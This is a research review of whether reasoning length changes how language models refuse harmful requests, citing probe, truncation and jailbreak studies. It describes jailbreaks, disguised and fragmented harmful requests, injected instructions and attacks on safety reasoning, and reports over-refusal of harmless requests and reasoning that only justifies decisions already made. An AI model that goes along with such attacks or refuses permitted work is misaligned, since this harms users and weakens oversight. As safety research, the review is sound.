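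An average over all harmful requests can hide this effect. Suppose that one harmful request in five has such a disguise, while the rest have a drift rate of 1 in the right direction. Misses across all harmful requests fall from 27% at time 1 to 18.6% at time 4, then rise to 19.5% by time 16. An experimenter who looked only at the total might conclude that reasoning soon stops mattering, when in fact it would still be reducing misses on the plain requests and increasing them on the disguised ones.

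**Extra reasoning time does not help if the model extracts all the evidence about whether a request is harmful in the single pass in which it reads the prompt.** The drift rate during reasoning is then zero, and harmful compliance should be the same after 100 reasoning tokens as after 10,000. The best threshold is also zero, as Bogacz and colleagues note of uninformative evidence in general, which means answering immediately. Cutting the computation within that first pass could still make decisions worse, since all the evidence is extracted there.

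Together, the five predictions could fit almost any result, because more reasoning may help, do nothing or hurt, depending on the drift rate. Experimenters can test the theory only if they can identify beforehand which requests are hard, which are disguised and which way the model initially leans. It would support the theory if more time helped on ambiguous requests and hurt on disguised ones, and count against it if time affected all kinds of request equally.

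### Reasoning tokens are not fresh evidence

The main objection to applying this theory to language models is that reasoning tokens aren't independent observations. Wald's test multiplies likelihood ratios, which is valid only if the observations are independent given the true hypothesis. Each new day of prices gives the financial adviser information that the earlier days didn't contain, whereas the model generates each reasoning token from the prompt and the tokens it has already written. A decider who had extracted everything from the prompt would therefore learn nothing more from the reasoning about whether the request was harmful.

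Real models do not immediately use all the information in a prompt. For example, a prompt might list five ordinary chemicals, and the danger might become apparent only when the model works out what they produce together.

An unchanging prompt doesn't rule out evidence accumulation in a language model, and human memory offers a partial precedent. *Cognitive Control of Working Memory* (2021) describes the evidence in the drift-diffusion model as noisy samples taken from a stimulus or from its trace in memory. The drift-diffusion model describes decisions well even when people get no new information from outside, as when they try to recall whether a word was on a list. A language model that searches the web during its reasoning does receive new evidence.

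This reply answers only part of the objection, because the formulas also need the noise in successive samples to be independent. Suppose that a model considers a request n times and that the errors of any two attempts have a correlation of ρ. The n attempts are then worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred attempts are worth about nine, and no number of attempts is ever worth more than ten. If the model misunderstands a technical term in the prompt, it may repeat that misunderstanding at every step. Counting each repetition as new support would also make it far too confident.

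Errors can reinforce themselves as well. A model that has written "this looks like a routine chemistry question" will read that sentence when it generates the next one. Busemeyer and Townsend's variant of the drift-diffusion model, which Bogacz and colleagues analyse, can represent this by making the evidence feed back on itself:

dx = (λx + A) dt + c dW

When λ is positive, any lean towards one answer grows by itself, so early evidence counts for more than late evidence. With a drift rate, noise and λ all equal to 1, and a cut-off of 0, errors are 17% at time 1, 8.2% at time 4 and 7.9% at time 9. Without this feedback (λ = 0), they would be 16%, 2.3% and 0.1%. The feedback barely reduces accuracy in a short deliberation, but it removes most of the benefit of a long one, because by then the process is mostly amplifying its early lean.

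A reasoning model might behave like this, or it might correct its mistakes, which would keep the later tokens useful. The mathematics doesn't determine which, so researchers would have to measure a model's leaning at successive points in its reasoning and see whether it still changes after the first few sentences.

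## Do models weigh a request as they reason, or decide at the start?

Less reasoning should weaken refusals only if a model is still weighing the request as it reasons. If it decides while reading the prompt, its reasoning mostly justifies a choice it has already made. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested which description fits four reasoning models. They could usually predict the outcome before the model had written any reasoning, and the later part of the reasoning rarely seemed to matter.

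### Predicting a refusal from the first token

The four models were Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They have roughly 7 to 20 billion weights each, which anyone can download. Each model answered 2,500 harmful prompts, of which 2,000 were jailbreaks, and 2,885 harmless ones, most of which looked dangerous. Ri and colleagues avoided easier tests because some of the models already made almost no mistakes on them. Four guard models, which are classifiers trained to judge the safety of text, labelled each final answer as a refusal or not. An answer counted as a refusal if at least three guard models labelled it as one.

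At every token, a language model computes a long list of numbers, its hidden state, from which it chooses the next token. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from this state. Ri and colleagues trained a probe to predict, from the hidden state at the first reasoning token, whether the model would eventually refuse. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen refused prompt higher than a randomly chosen answered one. The probe reached 0.84–0.95, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Its yes-or-no predictions were right 76–88% of the time, with refusals and compliances weighted equally.

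A probe that saw only the first word, without the hidden state, did little or no better than chance. When probes were placed along the prompt, the signal was weak for most of its length and rose sharply near the end, so it exists once the model has finished reading. The AUROC range of 0.84–0.95 comes from testing the harmful and harmless sets separately, so the signal doesn't just reflect which set a prompt came from. With the sets combined, the AUROC was 0.90–0.97.

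Ri and colleagues also measured the distance between the hidden states of eventual refusals and eventual compliances throughout the reasoning. It was large at the first token, small in the middle and large again at the end. The dip in the middle is weak evidence against gradual accumulation of evidence, which might be expected to increase the distance steadily. A hidden state in the middle of the reasoning also reflects the sentence the model is writing, and this could hide the decision from a measure that looks at one token at a time. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with ordinary exam questions, where probes that read single tokens predicted the model's answer hardly better than chance, while probes that combined many tokens did well.

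### Cutting the reasoning short

The next test looked at whether later reasoning affects the outcome. For each prompt, Ri and colleagues generated eight reasoning texts and cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. From every cut, the model gave eight final answers without reasoning any further. If a share q of those eight answers are refusals, their disagreement is

disagreement = 4q(1 − q)

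This measure of disagreement is 0 when all eight outcomes match and 1 when they split evenly. Eight coin tosses would give 0.875 on average. The models averaged less than 0.2 when their reasoning was cut at the 20% point, and the average fell further with later cuts. One differing outcome gives 0.44, so more than half of the cuts at the 20% point must have produced eight identical outcomes.

Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first 20% of the reasoning. Their test supports a weaker claim, because it compares answers from the same cut with each other, not with the answer after full reasoning. If a model complied all eight times at 20% and refused all eight times at 100%, the disagreement would be zero at both points even though the outcome had reversed. The test also makes the model answer immediately, so it measures which answer the model favors at the cut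 and can't show what it would have decided with more reasoning.

They also compared each model with its reasoning switched on and off, using 32 answers per prompt in each condition. Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same majority outcome, depending on the model and the set of prompts. Reasoning therefore changed the outcome for as many as 30% of prompts, which is a lot if reasoning only justifies choices already made. But it did not make any model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. With reasoning, Qwen, Olmo and Phi tended to comply more often with both kinds of request, while GPT-OSS refused more of both.

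Most of the harmful prompts were disguised, and evidence accumulation theory predicts that extra time makes errors on them more likely. The results might have been more favourable to reasoning if the harmful requests had been plain.

### Changes of mind that change nothing

Reasoning texts often read like deliberation, with a worry about harm in one sentence and a reason to help in the next. Ri and colleagues tested whether such swings affect the answer, using 500 prompts with four reasoning texts each. Three commercial models labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, compliance or neither. Only 15–34% of the texts contained a swing from one side to the other. For each swing, the tested model generated 100 final answers from the point just before it and 100 from just after.

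The outcome was already settled before about 74% of swings, with at least 95 of the 100 answers agreeing. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of swings had no statistically significant effect. The rest nearly always moved the outcome in the direction of the text. These occurred about once in every five to eleven reasoning texts, so real reconsideration happens, but not often.

A swing in the reasoning that doesn't change the answer may still be real deliberation. Someone who considers an objection and finds it weak should end up where they began. A sample of 100 answers also can't detect a change in the chance of refusal from, say, 99% to 99.9%, so evidence could keep accumulating after nearly all the answers agree. This would matter for describing the process, but much less for a company deciding when to stop the reasoning, because stopping after that point would seldom change the answer.

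### Attempts to add deliberation

Ri and colleagues then tested nine published methods for making reasoning models safer. Three add text while the model reasons. SafePath, for example, starts the reasoning with "Let's think about safety first." The other six retrain the model. None of the 36 combinations of method and model reduced both harmful compliance and over-refusal, and 32 increased over-refusal. With SafePath, Phi's harmful compliance fell from 47% to 32%, but its over-refusal rose from 38.5% to 71.9%, so it refused harmless requests more often than harmful ones.

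The three methods that add text also made swings rarer in most cases. Ri and colleagues therefore argue that these methods work by pushing the model towards refusal, and that they don't make it deliberate more.

For some of the retraining methods, this judgement seems too harsh. RAPO trains a model to match the amount of safety reasoning to the risk of the prompt. Its results were mixed:

| Model | Harmful compliance, before → after | Over-refusal, before → after | Refusal gap in points, before → after |
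|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 34.7% | 6.0% → 35.0% | 7.1 → 30.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% → 17.7% | 21.2% → 49.9% | 8.2 → 32.4 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 55.4% | 38.5% → 53.4% | 14.2 → −8.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% → 44.0% | 44.9% → 67.5% | 28.6 → −11.5 |

RAPO made Qwen and Olmo refuse many more harmless requests, but it widened the gap between their refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. Greater caution alone probably can't explain this. Assuming the evidence of harm is normally distributed with equal spread for both kinds of request, if RAPO had only moved Olmo's threshold for refusing, the same fall in harmful compliance would have raised over-refusal to about 75%. It rose to 49.9%, so Olmo apparently became better at telling the two kinds of request apart. The opposite happened with Phi and GPT-OSS, possibly in part because Ri and colleagues had to adapt RAPO to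 those models' formats.

### How the wording of the reasoning affects the outcome

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether the reasoning text affects the decision. For each of 2,446 prompts, they generated five reasoning texts and five final answers from each text, and scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). In all four models tested, answers that shared a reasoning text varied less than answers that didn't, so the prompt alone did not determine the outcome. Sharing a text lowered the average standard deviation from 0.212 to 0.108 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 0.045 to 0.003 in GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS's decision was almost certain once it had written its reasoning, but its answers to most prompts hardly varied even across different reasoning texts, so the choice of text made a difference for only a minority of prompts.

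Yamaguchi and colleagues then selected 32 prompts per model for which the outcome clearly depended on the reasoning. They cut the reasoning after each sentence and had the model write the rest, including the answer, ten times. In the DeepSeek model, the first sentence often settled the outcome. In GPT-OSS, the outcomes converged more gradually.

The DeepSeek model's dependence on its opening sentence is hard to describe as weighing. On a request about identity theft, it complied almost every time when it opened by treating the question as its own problem to solve, and refused every time when it opened by noting that someone was asking for this. Neither opening added any evidence about the request. The previous section's model with feedback, in which any early lean toward one option grows by itself, describes this behaviour better than the standard drift-diffusion model.

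The DeepSeek model is distilled, so it learned to reason by imitating texts written by a larger model. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to produce text that looks like deliberation without learning to deliberate. GPT-OSS was explicitly trained to reason about safety rules, but it is also bigger, so the comparison can't separate the effects of training and size.

Both studies tested Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and both found that most prompts have a stable outcome. Their results seem to conflict on GPT-OSS, which settles within the first fifth of its reasoning in one study and gradually in the other. The difference in prompts could explain this, since Ri and colleagues averaged over all of theirs, while Yamaguchi and colleagues selected the few that could go either way. The methods also measure different things. Making the model answer immediately shows its current leaning,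 while letting it continue reasoning shows whether the outcome is still open. The second method is better for testing whether models decide at the start.

Several experiments directly changed how the reasoning begins. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) made two distilled models start their reasoning with the word "Safety". Harmful compliance fell from 37% to 4% in one and from 49% to 20% in the other. This confirms that the beginning has great influence, but it also shows that reading the prompt hadn't fixed the outcome, since one added word could change it. When the researchers used a whole sentence about safety instead, errors on a test of over-refusal rose from 5% to 22% and from 13% to 38%, similar to the results for SafePath.

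Text written later in the reasoning also has some influence. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) altered the hidden states of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to push it from refusal to compliance. This succeeded in 39% of cases when they kept the original reasoning text, 70% when they removed it, and 94% when the model rewrote its reasoning under the same push. The original text evidently helped sustain the refusal.

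GPT-OSS-20B can also reverse its decision when someone else supplies the reasoning. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) inserted analysis that presented harmless requests as harmful, and the model refused all seven. Analysis that excused harmful requests turned six of ten refusals into compliance, and five of ten in a repeat. The samples are tiny, and the model seldom writes such one-sided analysis against its own first leaning. These results show that its reasoning can overturn a decision, while those of Ri and colleagues suggest that it rarely does.

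### Early answers on ordinary tasks

Reasoning models often settle on an answer early when a question is unrelated to safety. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, stopped models after each sentence of their reasoning and had them answer at once. Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of queries. After its last change, it wrote another 760 tokens on average, which would keep a user waiting 7.6 seconds at 100 tokens a second. Stopping the reasoning when a probe detected that the answer had settled could save about 500 tokens per query and lose less than 2% in accuracy.

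The average of 32% covers very different tasks. These are the shares of queries in which the answer never changed, ignoring brief flips:

| Task | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 98.8% | 96.1% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0% | 63.6% |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 97.3% |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 23.5% | 14.6% |

A model can often tell which tool to use from the request alone, but it usually has to calculate a numerical answer. Refusal could resemble either task. A model only has to recognise a plain request for help with a crime, but it may have to reason to find the danger in a list of ordinary chemicals. Deciding at the start would do little harm with the plain request but could do a lot with the list.

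Boppana and colleagues found a similar split in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, and GPT-OSS-120B. On exam questions that mostly required recall, their probes could detect the final answer almost from the beginning, long before it could be inferred from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the answer became detectable gradually as the text progressed. This is some of the best evidence that an early signal often reflects an easy question. Reasoning on hard questions is not necessarily all useful, though. Datta and colleagues found that even on difficult tests, 32–67% of the reasoning tokens came after the last change of answer.

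Judging whether a social interaction is acceptable is perhaps the ordinary task closest to a safety decision. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports results on this task for five chat models that don't have a separate reasoning stage but can reason step by step when asked. Before the reasoning began, a probe predicted the judgement with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model. Reasoning changed accuracy by less than three percentage points, and lowered it slightly in four of the five models. On logical deduction, where reasoning helped the most overall, the probes' AUROC was only 0.69–0.88. If judging harm is mostly like judging social acceptability, one would expect models to decide early and benefit little from reasoning.

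GPT-OSS-20B can also decide slowly. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had it move through a small maze and measured the probability of each of four moves throughout its reasoning. The move it finally made had a probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. The most probable move changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through. This looks much more like accumulation, even though GPT-OSS-20B is one of the models that Ri and colleagues found to settle early on refusals. Early commitment is therefore not a fixed property of the model, and is probably related to the task or to how the model learned to refuse.

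### What remains of the accumulation picture

An early signal of the model's decision can arise in at least three ways. The request may be easy enough to decide just from reading it. The model may lean so strongly towards one answer at the start that later evidence is too weak to change it. Or the model may have already decided and stopped considering evidence. The reasoning would be pure after-the-fact justification only in the last case.

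Easy requests probably explain part of the results, even though Ri and colleagues chose difficult tests. The tests are difficult in that models fail them, but a model can fail by making the wrong decision early and confidently. Qwen complied with 87% of the harmful prompts, presumably because many of the disguises worked completely, and it may have treated those prompts as easy, harmless requests.

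A strong starting point can't by itself explain the probe's success, because it is the same for every request and so can't be used to tell requests apart. The probe must be picking up something from the prompt. But if a model starts out leaning heavily towards compliance, a few doubts during its reasoning won't be enough to produce a refusal, which could explain why so many swings had no effect.

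The probe's accuracy also leaves room for reasoning to matter. Suppose that reading the prompt moves the evidence by one amount and reasoning moves it by another, independent amount, and that both are normally distributed around the cut-off. A perfect probe of the evidence after reading would then predict the final decision with

accuracy = ½ + arcsin(√s) / π

where s is the share of the variation in the final evidence that comes from reading. If reading and reasoning contribute equally, s is ½ and the accuracy is 75%. The lowest accuracy that Ri and colleagues found, 76%, corresponds to a share of just over half, and the highest, 88%, to about 86%. Real probes make mistakes of their own, so the true shares are probably higher. Still, a probe can look impressive while a substantial part of the evidence is yet to come.

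A signal can also predict a decision without causing it. A probe might detect how harmful a prompt looks, while that appearance could affect the decision by a separate route. Researchers can test for this by changing the hidden state along the probe's direction. When Cox and colleagues did so, they often flipped the answers of chat models but rarely those of the one reasoning model they tested. Okcu and colleagues could read from GPT-OSS's hidden states how settled its decision was, but pushing those states towards a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push. Replacing the reasoning text worked far better. Ri and colleagues didn't intervene on their first-token signal, so their results show only that it predicts the outcome.

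When deciding whether to refuse, these models seem to get nearly all their evidence on most requests from reading the prompt and writing the first few sentences of their reasoning. After that, the drift rate is close to zero. The reasoning does more than justify a decision already made, because switching it on changes the outcome for up to three prompts in ten, and a different opening can reverse the outcome. Cutting the last half of the reasoning would probably change few refusals. Removing all of it would change more, and could make the model either safer or less safe.

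### What a test on frontier models would need

All the models in these refusal experiments are small by current standards, and companies may train their best models quite differently. Ri and colleagues repeated only their separation measure on a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and found the same pattern. Size might even strengthen the early signal. When Boppana and colleagues compared DeepSeek models on the same exam questions, the largest model's final answer was the easiest to read early on, probably because it had learned more of the answers. A frontier model might likewise immediately detect a danger that an 8-billion-parameter model has to work out. To find out whether a frontier model ever deliberates about safety, researchers would need requests that are ambiguous for that particular model.

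Running the test would also require access that ordinary customers don't have. Companies often hide the reasoning text and don't let outsiders read hidden states, cut the reasoning at a chosen sentence or replace part of it. They would have to run the test themselves or open their systems to researchers. Any separate safety filter would have to be off, because it could produce refusals unrelated to the model's reasoning.

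A good test would sort prompts in advance into plain, ambiguous and disguised requests, with harmless counterparts for each. Researchers would interrupt the model's reasoning at several points, have it either answer immediately or finish reasoning, and compare both answers with the one it gives after uninterrupted reasoning. They could also swap reasoning between prompts to see which parts affect the answer. If the answers to ambiguous prompts were already the same 20% of the way through the reasoning as at the end, strong models would also be committing early. If the answers kept changing, and mostly improved, users would lose some protection whenever a company shortened the reasoning to reduce the wait.

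## Does less reasoning make models comply with harmful requests?

OpenAI trains its reasoning models to think about safety before they answer. In deliberative alignment, a method Guan and colleagues introduced in December 2024, the model first learns from examples of reasoning that cite a written safety rule and apply it to the request. It then practises on further requests, and a second model with access to the rules grades its answers. After this training, the model can recall the rules without having them in its prompt.

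The argument for teaching a model safety rules is that it can work out whether they apply to requests its trainers never thought of, whereas a model that has only seen examples of bad requests may not recognise an unfamiliar one. OpenAI reported that o1, an early reasoning model, resisted jailbreaks better than the older GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. But the two models were also trained differently, so the comparison can't show what happens when the same model reasons less.

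### Clear rules and unclear ones

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how much o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned while under several kinds of attack. They did not train the models to resist these attacks.

Some of the tasks had an unambiguous rule. In one, a model had to solve a sum and ignore inserted text meant to make it answer 42. In another, it had to answer a factual question from a web page that also contained hostile instructions. More reasoning made attacks on these tasks less successful, and in many cases their success rate fell towards zero. But for misuse requests, such as one for help with plagiarism, attacks in some settings succeeded just as often when the model reasoned for longer.

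Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge. More time helps a judge apply a clear law, but it doesn't make a vague law clearer. Even human graders often disagreed about whether an answer to a misuse request broke the rules, because the same answer could look like general information or enough detail to act on. An attacker who can reword a request can also look for a version that the rules don't clearly forbid.

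Ambiguity may not be the only reason for the difference. In many of the unambiguous tasks, the prompt contained the rule, while for misuse requests the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. Longer reasoning might help mainly when the prompt contains the rule.

In some cases, a little more reasoning made attacks more successful, and further reasoning made them less so. Zaremba and colleagues point out that a model needs some computation to follow an attacker's instructions. A model that does very little reasoning can therefore look safe only because it fails to carry out those instructions.

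In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) controlled the amount of computation more tightly. They gave 12 downloadable reasoning models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, budgets of 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens. They made a model answer at once when it reached its budget and prompted it to continue if it stopped early. At 100 tokens a second, the smallest budget takes 1 second and the largest takes 160 seconds.

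Extra reasoning helped against two kinds of attack. With the smallest reasoning budget, QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of the instructions inserted into documents, and with the largest it ignored about 75%. The share of attempts in which it protected a secret in its prompt rose from around 60% to 80%. Wu and colleagues attribute these gains largely to the prompts, which told the model explicitly what to ignore or protect.

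The reasoning budget made hardly any difference on openly harmful requests, which covered 45 categories from personal insults to malware. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them whether it had 100 tokens or 16,000. It still answered about 30%, so a ceiling effect doesn't explain the result. The result fits the evidence that many models commit to a decision within the first few sentences. Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are often too ambiguous for longer reasoning to resolve.

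The smallest budget still allowed 100 tokens, which may be enough to decide about a plain request, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a company removes reasoning altogether. The refusal test also included no harmless requests, so over-refusal may have changed without being detected.

### Harm that the model has to infer

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on harmful aims that become apparent only when a model combines several pieces of information. The tests used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection. In one version, the model saw the whole request. In the others, it saw fragments that together implied the same aim without stating it. Some prompts contained only this material, while others mixed it into as much as 64,000 tokens of text from books.

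An automated judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, and Fu and colleagues counted every answer below 5 as safe. Partial help therefore counts as safe along with refusals, which probably makes the models look safer than they are.

With short prompts, the models were safe on 100% of the explicit requests. The average fell to 60% when the models had to combine two fragments, 54% when they had to follow a chain of three, and 52% when they also had to infer a missing link. With the longest prompts, the averages were 95% for explicit requests and 40–45% for the others. Individual models varied widely. With short prompts, GPT-OSS-120B was safe on 90–93% of the inferred requests and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 7–9%.

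These failures were mostly errors of judgement. A model can't fulfil a hidden aim without working out what it is, at least implicitly. GPT-OSS-20B also recovered the aim in 95–100% of cases when the fragments described something harmless.

More reasoning helped a good deal. These are the shares of safe answers that GPT-OSS-120B gave to inferred requests at three effort settings:

| Prompt | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
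|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments only | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| Fragments within 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |

With short prompts, nearly all the improvement came between low and medium effort, which is consistent with diminishing returns to time. With long prompts, going from medium to high effort helped almost as much as going from low to medium. A company that tested only short prompts might wrongly conclude that medium effort works as well as high effort on long documents.

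Fu and colleagues also looked at why GPT-OSS-20B failed, using prompts of 16,000 tokens. The waiting times below assume four characters per token and 100 tokens a second:

| Effort | Average reasoning | Approximate wait | Safe answers | Did not recognise the harm | Warned, but complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 characters | 0.8 seconds | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 1,949 characters | 4.9 seconds | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
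| High | 3,884 characters | 9.7 seconds | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

The first four extra seconds raised the share of safe answers by 53 percentage points, and the next five by 16. Most of the improvement came from the model recognising harm it had missed at low effort. Fu and colleagues suggest that working out a request's aim and judging that aim may compete for the same limited reasoning. If so, a model under time pressure could use nearly all its reasoning to understand the task and have little left to judge whether it should help.

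Extra caution alone probably can't explain this gain. At low effort, GPT-OSS-20B gave fully harmful answers to 93% of the prompts, so it refused at most 7%, and its refusal gap was at most 7 points. At what appears to be medium effort, it was safe on about 60% of the harmful prompts and still solved every harmless counterpart of the same length. If it had only become more cautious, it would probably have refused some of the harmless prompts too. The accuracies on harmless prompts are all multiples of 5%, which suggests a small sample, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

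Retraining a model to be more careful had a much clearer downside. Fu and colleagues tested a distilled 7-billion-parameter model retrained with two safety methods, SafePath and STAR-1. The share of safe answers to inferred requests rose from 34% to 82% with SafePath and to 55% with STAR-1. On a separate set of harmless questions, over-refusal rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with SafePath and to 36.4% with STAR-1.

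The results on reasoning effort come only from the two GPT-OSS models, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety rules. A model without such training might use the extra time to piece the request together more thoroughly and then help. GPT-OSS-20B is also one of the models that usually settled early on refusals in the experiments by Ri and colleagues. The two findings are compatible because the harm in those experiments was mostly visible in the request itself, even if disguised.

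### The effect on harmless requests

*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026) compares reasoning and non-reasoning models by their refusal gap. The models answered harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test, and harmless ones from OR-Bench. These are the gaps for five pairs, in percentage points:

| Reasoning model | Gap | Non-reasoning model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71 | DeepSeek-V3 | 54 |
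| QwQ-32B | 74 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 72 |
| o4-mini | 47 | GPT-4.1 Mini | 83 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 43 | Qwen3 235B Instruct | 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65 |

The reasoning model was reliably better in one pair and reliably worse in two, the pairs with o4-mini and Qwen3. According to the study, the other two differences were too small to interpret. Although o4-mini refused 96% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for GPT-4.1 Mini, it also refused 49% of harmless requests, compared with about 7% for GPT-4.1 Mini.

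Most of these pairs differ in their training, so they can't isolate the effect of reasoning. The closest comparison is between the two versions of Qwen3, which share a base model. The thinking version's refusal rate was 6.7 points lower on harmful requests and 15.3 points higher on harmless ones, so it was worse at telling the two apart. This result is evidence against the view that reasoning automatically improves refusals.

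The study also sorted 2,844 reasoning texts by how the model approached the decision. When the model weighed reasons on both sides, it was right on 81% of harmful requests and 81% of harmless ones. When it considered the request but treated the answer as obvious, it was right on 61% of harmful requests and 97% of harmless ones. When the text contained little or no safety reasoning, the model was right on 59% of harmful requests and 89% of harmless ones.

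The study calls the second pattern a red flag because its errors fall mainly on harmful requests. Yet the refusal gap is similar for both patterns, at 62 points for texts that weigh both sides and 58 for those that treat the answer as obvious, so the patterns differ mostly in how readily the model refuses. The prompts that lead a model to weigh both sides are probably also harder, so it is difficult to tell what the weighing contributed.

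DeepSeek-R1 was the only clear success. The study attributes this to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. A distilled model trained only to imitate R1's reasoning texts refused 65% of harmful requests, compared with 85% for R1, and both had an over-refusal rate of 8%. The distilled model's reasoning was longer than R1's, so length alone did not produce good judgement. However, the distilled model is much smaller than R1, which may explain part of the difference.

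### When reasoning works against a refusal

Extra time should increase errors when most of the evidence is misleading. Jailbreaks have succeeded more often against some models with thinking switched on than with it off. The successful cases tended to involve an educational purpose and very long reasoning, and the models often gave harmful answers even though they recognised that the question was harmful. The reasoning in these cases may have been long because the prompt was difficult, but that doesn't affect the comparison between thinking on and off.

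Attackers can also target the safety reasoning itself. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* cites one such attack, by Kuo and colleagues (2025), that reduced refusal rates from 98% to below 2%. Deliberative alignment makes refusals depend on reasoning, which gives attackers another thing to manipulate.

Longer reasoning can also do harm when users can read it, because a model can write out much of what the user wanted before refusing in its final answer. Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning text for harmful content, ignoring the final answer, and found that safety scores on harmful requests fell with each increase in reasoning. The total drop between the smallest and largest reasoning budgets was 20–40%.

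Their explanation is a matter of probability. If each reasoning token has at least a chance p of containing something harmful, then

chance of harmful content in L tokens ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

With p at one in ten thousand, the chance is at least 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The assumption is rather strong, since a model that has settled on a refusal may write thousands of tokens with practically no risk. But a text keeps everything already in it as it grows, so this measure can only stay the same or get worse.

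Refusal rates in the final answers stayed flat, although this result is sometimes described as a reversal of the benefits of reasoning. It matters most for downloadable models and for services that display their reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from users removes much of the problem, but Wu and colleagues point out that a model may use tools while it reasons, and so may take a harmful action before it reaches a final answer in which it could refuse.

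### What the developers' own tests show

Companies test their models on harmful and harmless requests before release, and such tests could in principle show how reasoning affects the strongest models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) gives results for five models. The table converts the card's rates of harmless responses into rates of unsafe ones. In Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product, every conversation begins with a system prompt, which is a standing set of instructions.

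| Model | Unsafe responses, no system prompt | Over-refusal, no system prompt | Unsafe responses, Claude.ai | Over-refusal, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0% | 0.47% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 0.09% | 1.46% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.59% | 0.80% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.01% | 0.46% | 0.59% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.91% | 0.03% | – | – |

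The table doesn't show the effect of thinking, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 combines the results with and without thinking wherever developers can choose between them. If both settings count equally, the 3.66% for Opus 5 could be an average of 1% with thinking and 6.32% without it, or the other way round. Opus 5 gives fewer unsafe responses on Claude.ai, where thinking is always enabled, but the system prompt is also different there.

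Claude Fable 5.1 has thinking enabled everywhere, yet it gave the most unsafe responses without a system prompt. Enabling thinking doesn't guarantee much reasoning, though, because the model can still skip it. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 was on requests about illegal substances. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details, such as how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades this test strictly, and many of the failing responses actively discouraged drug use.

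With the system prompt, Fable 5.1's unsafe responses fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, though it also refused about one in 300 harmless requests. Anthropic attributes the drop to the prompt's safety instructions, which fits the experiments in which models did better when the prompt contained a clear rule. A longer prompt also adds little delay, so for ordinary harmful requests, a developer who needs fast responses may gain more from a few written rules than from a higher effort setting.

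Anthropic's earlier *Claude 4.1 System Card* reported results for standard and extended thinking separately. Claude Opus 4.1 refused harmful requests slightly more reliably than Opus 4 in both modes, and its overall rate of harmless responses was 98.76%, compared with 97.27% for Opus 4. The improvement in both modes suggests that the gain came from training rather than longer reasoning.

For the next version, Claude Opus 4.5, the LessWrong commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* describes the harmful-request test as saturated at 99.78%. With only about two failures per thousand requests, even a large relative effect of reasoning is hard to see. Over-refusal on the harmless-request test was 0.23% and was higher with extended thinking. With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic introduced harder versions of both tests, which would be better suited to comparing effort levels.

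Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model seldom refused harmless requests but gave slightly more unsafe responses than Opus 5, again mainly about illegal substances. OpenAI's results for the two versions of GPT-5.2 can't isolate the effect of reasoning either.

Reasoning effort could make a much larger difference in long conversations, where models fail more often. Without a system prompt, the five Claude models in the table responded appropriately throughout only 54–69% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, with margins of error of 9 to 14 points. Comparing effort settings on such conversations would be more informative than another test of single requests that nearly every model passes.

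### Telling a model to hurry

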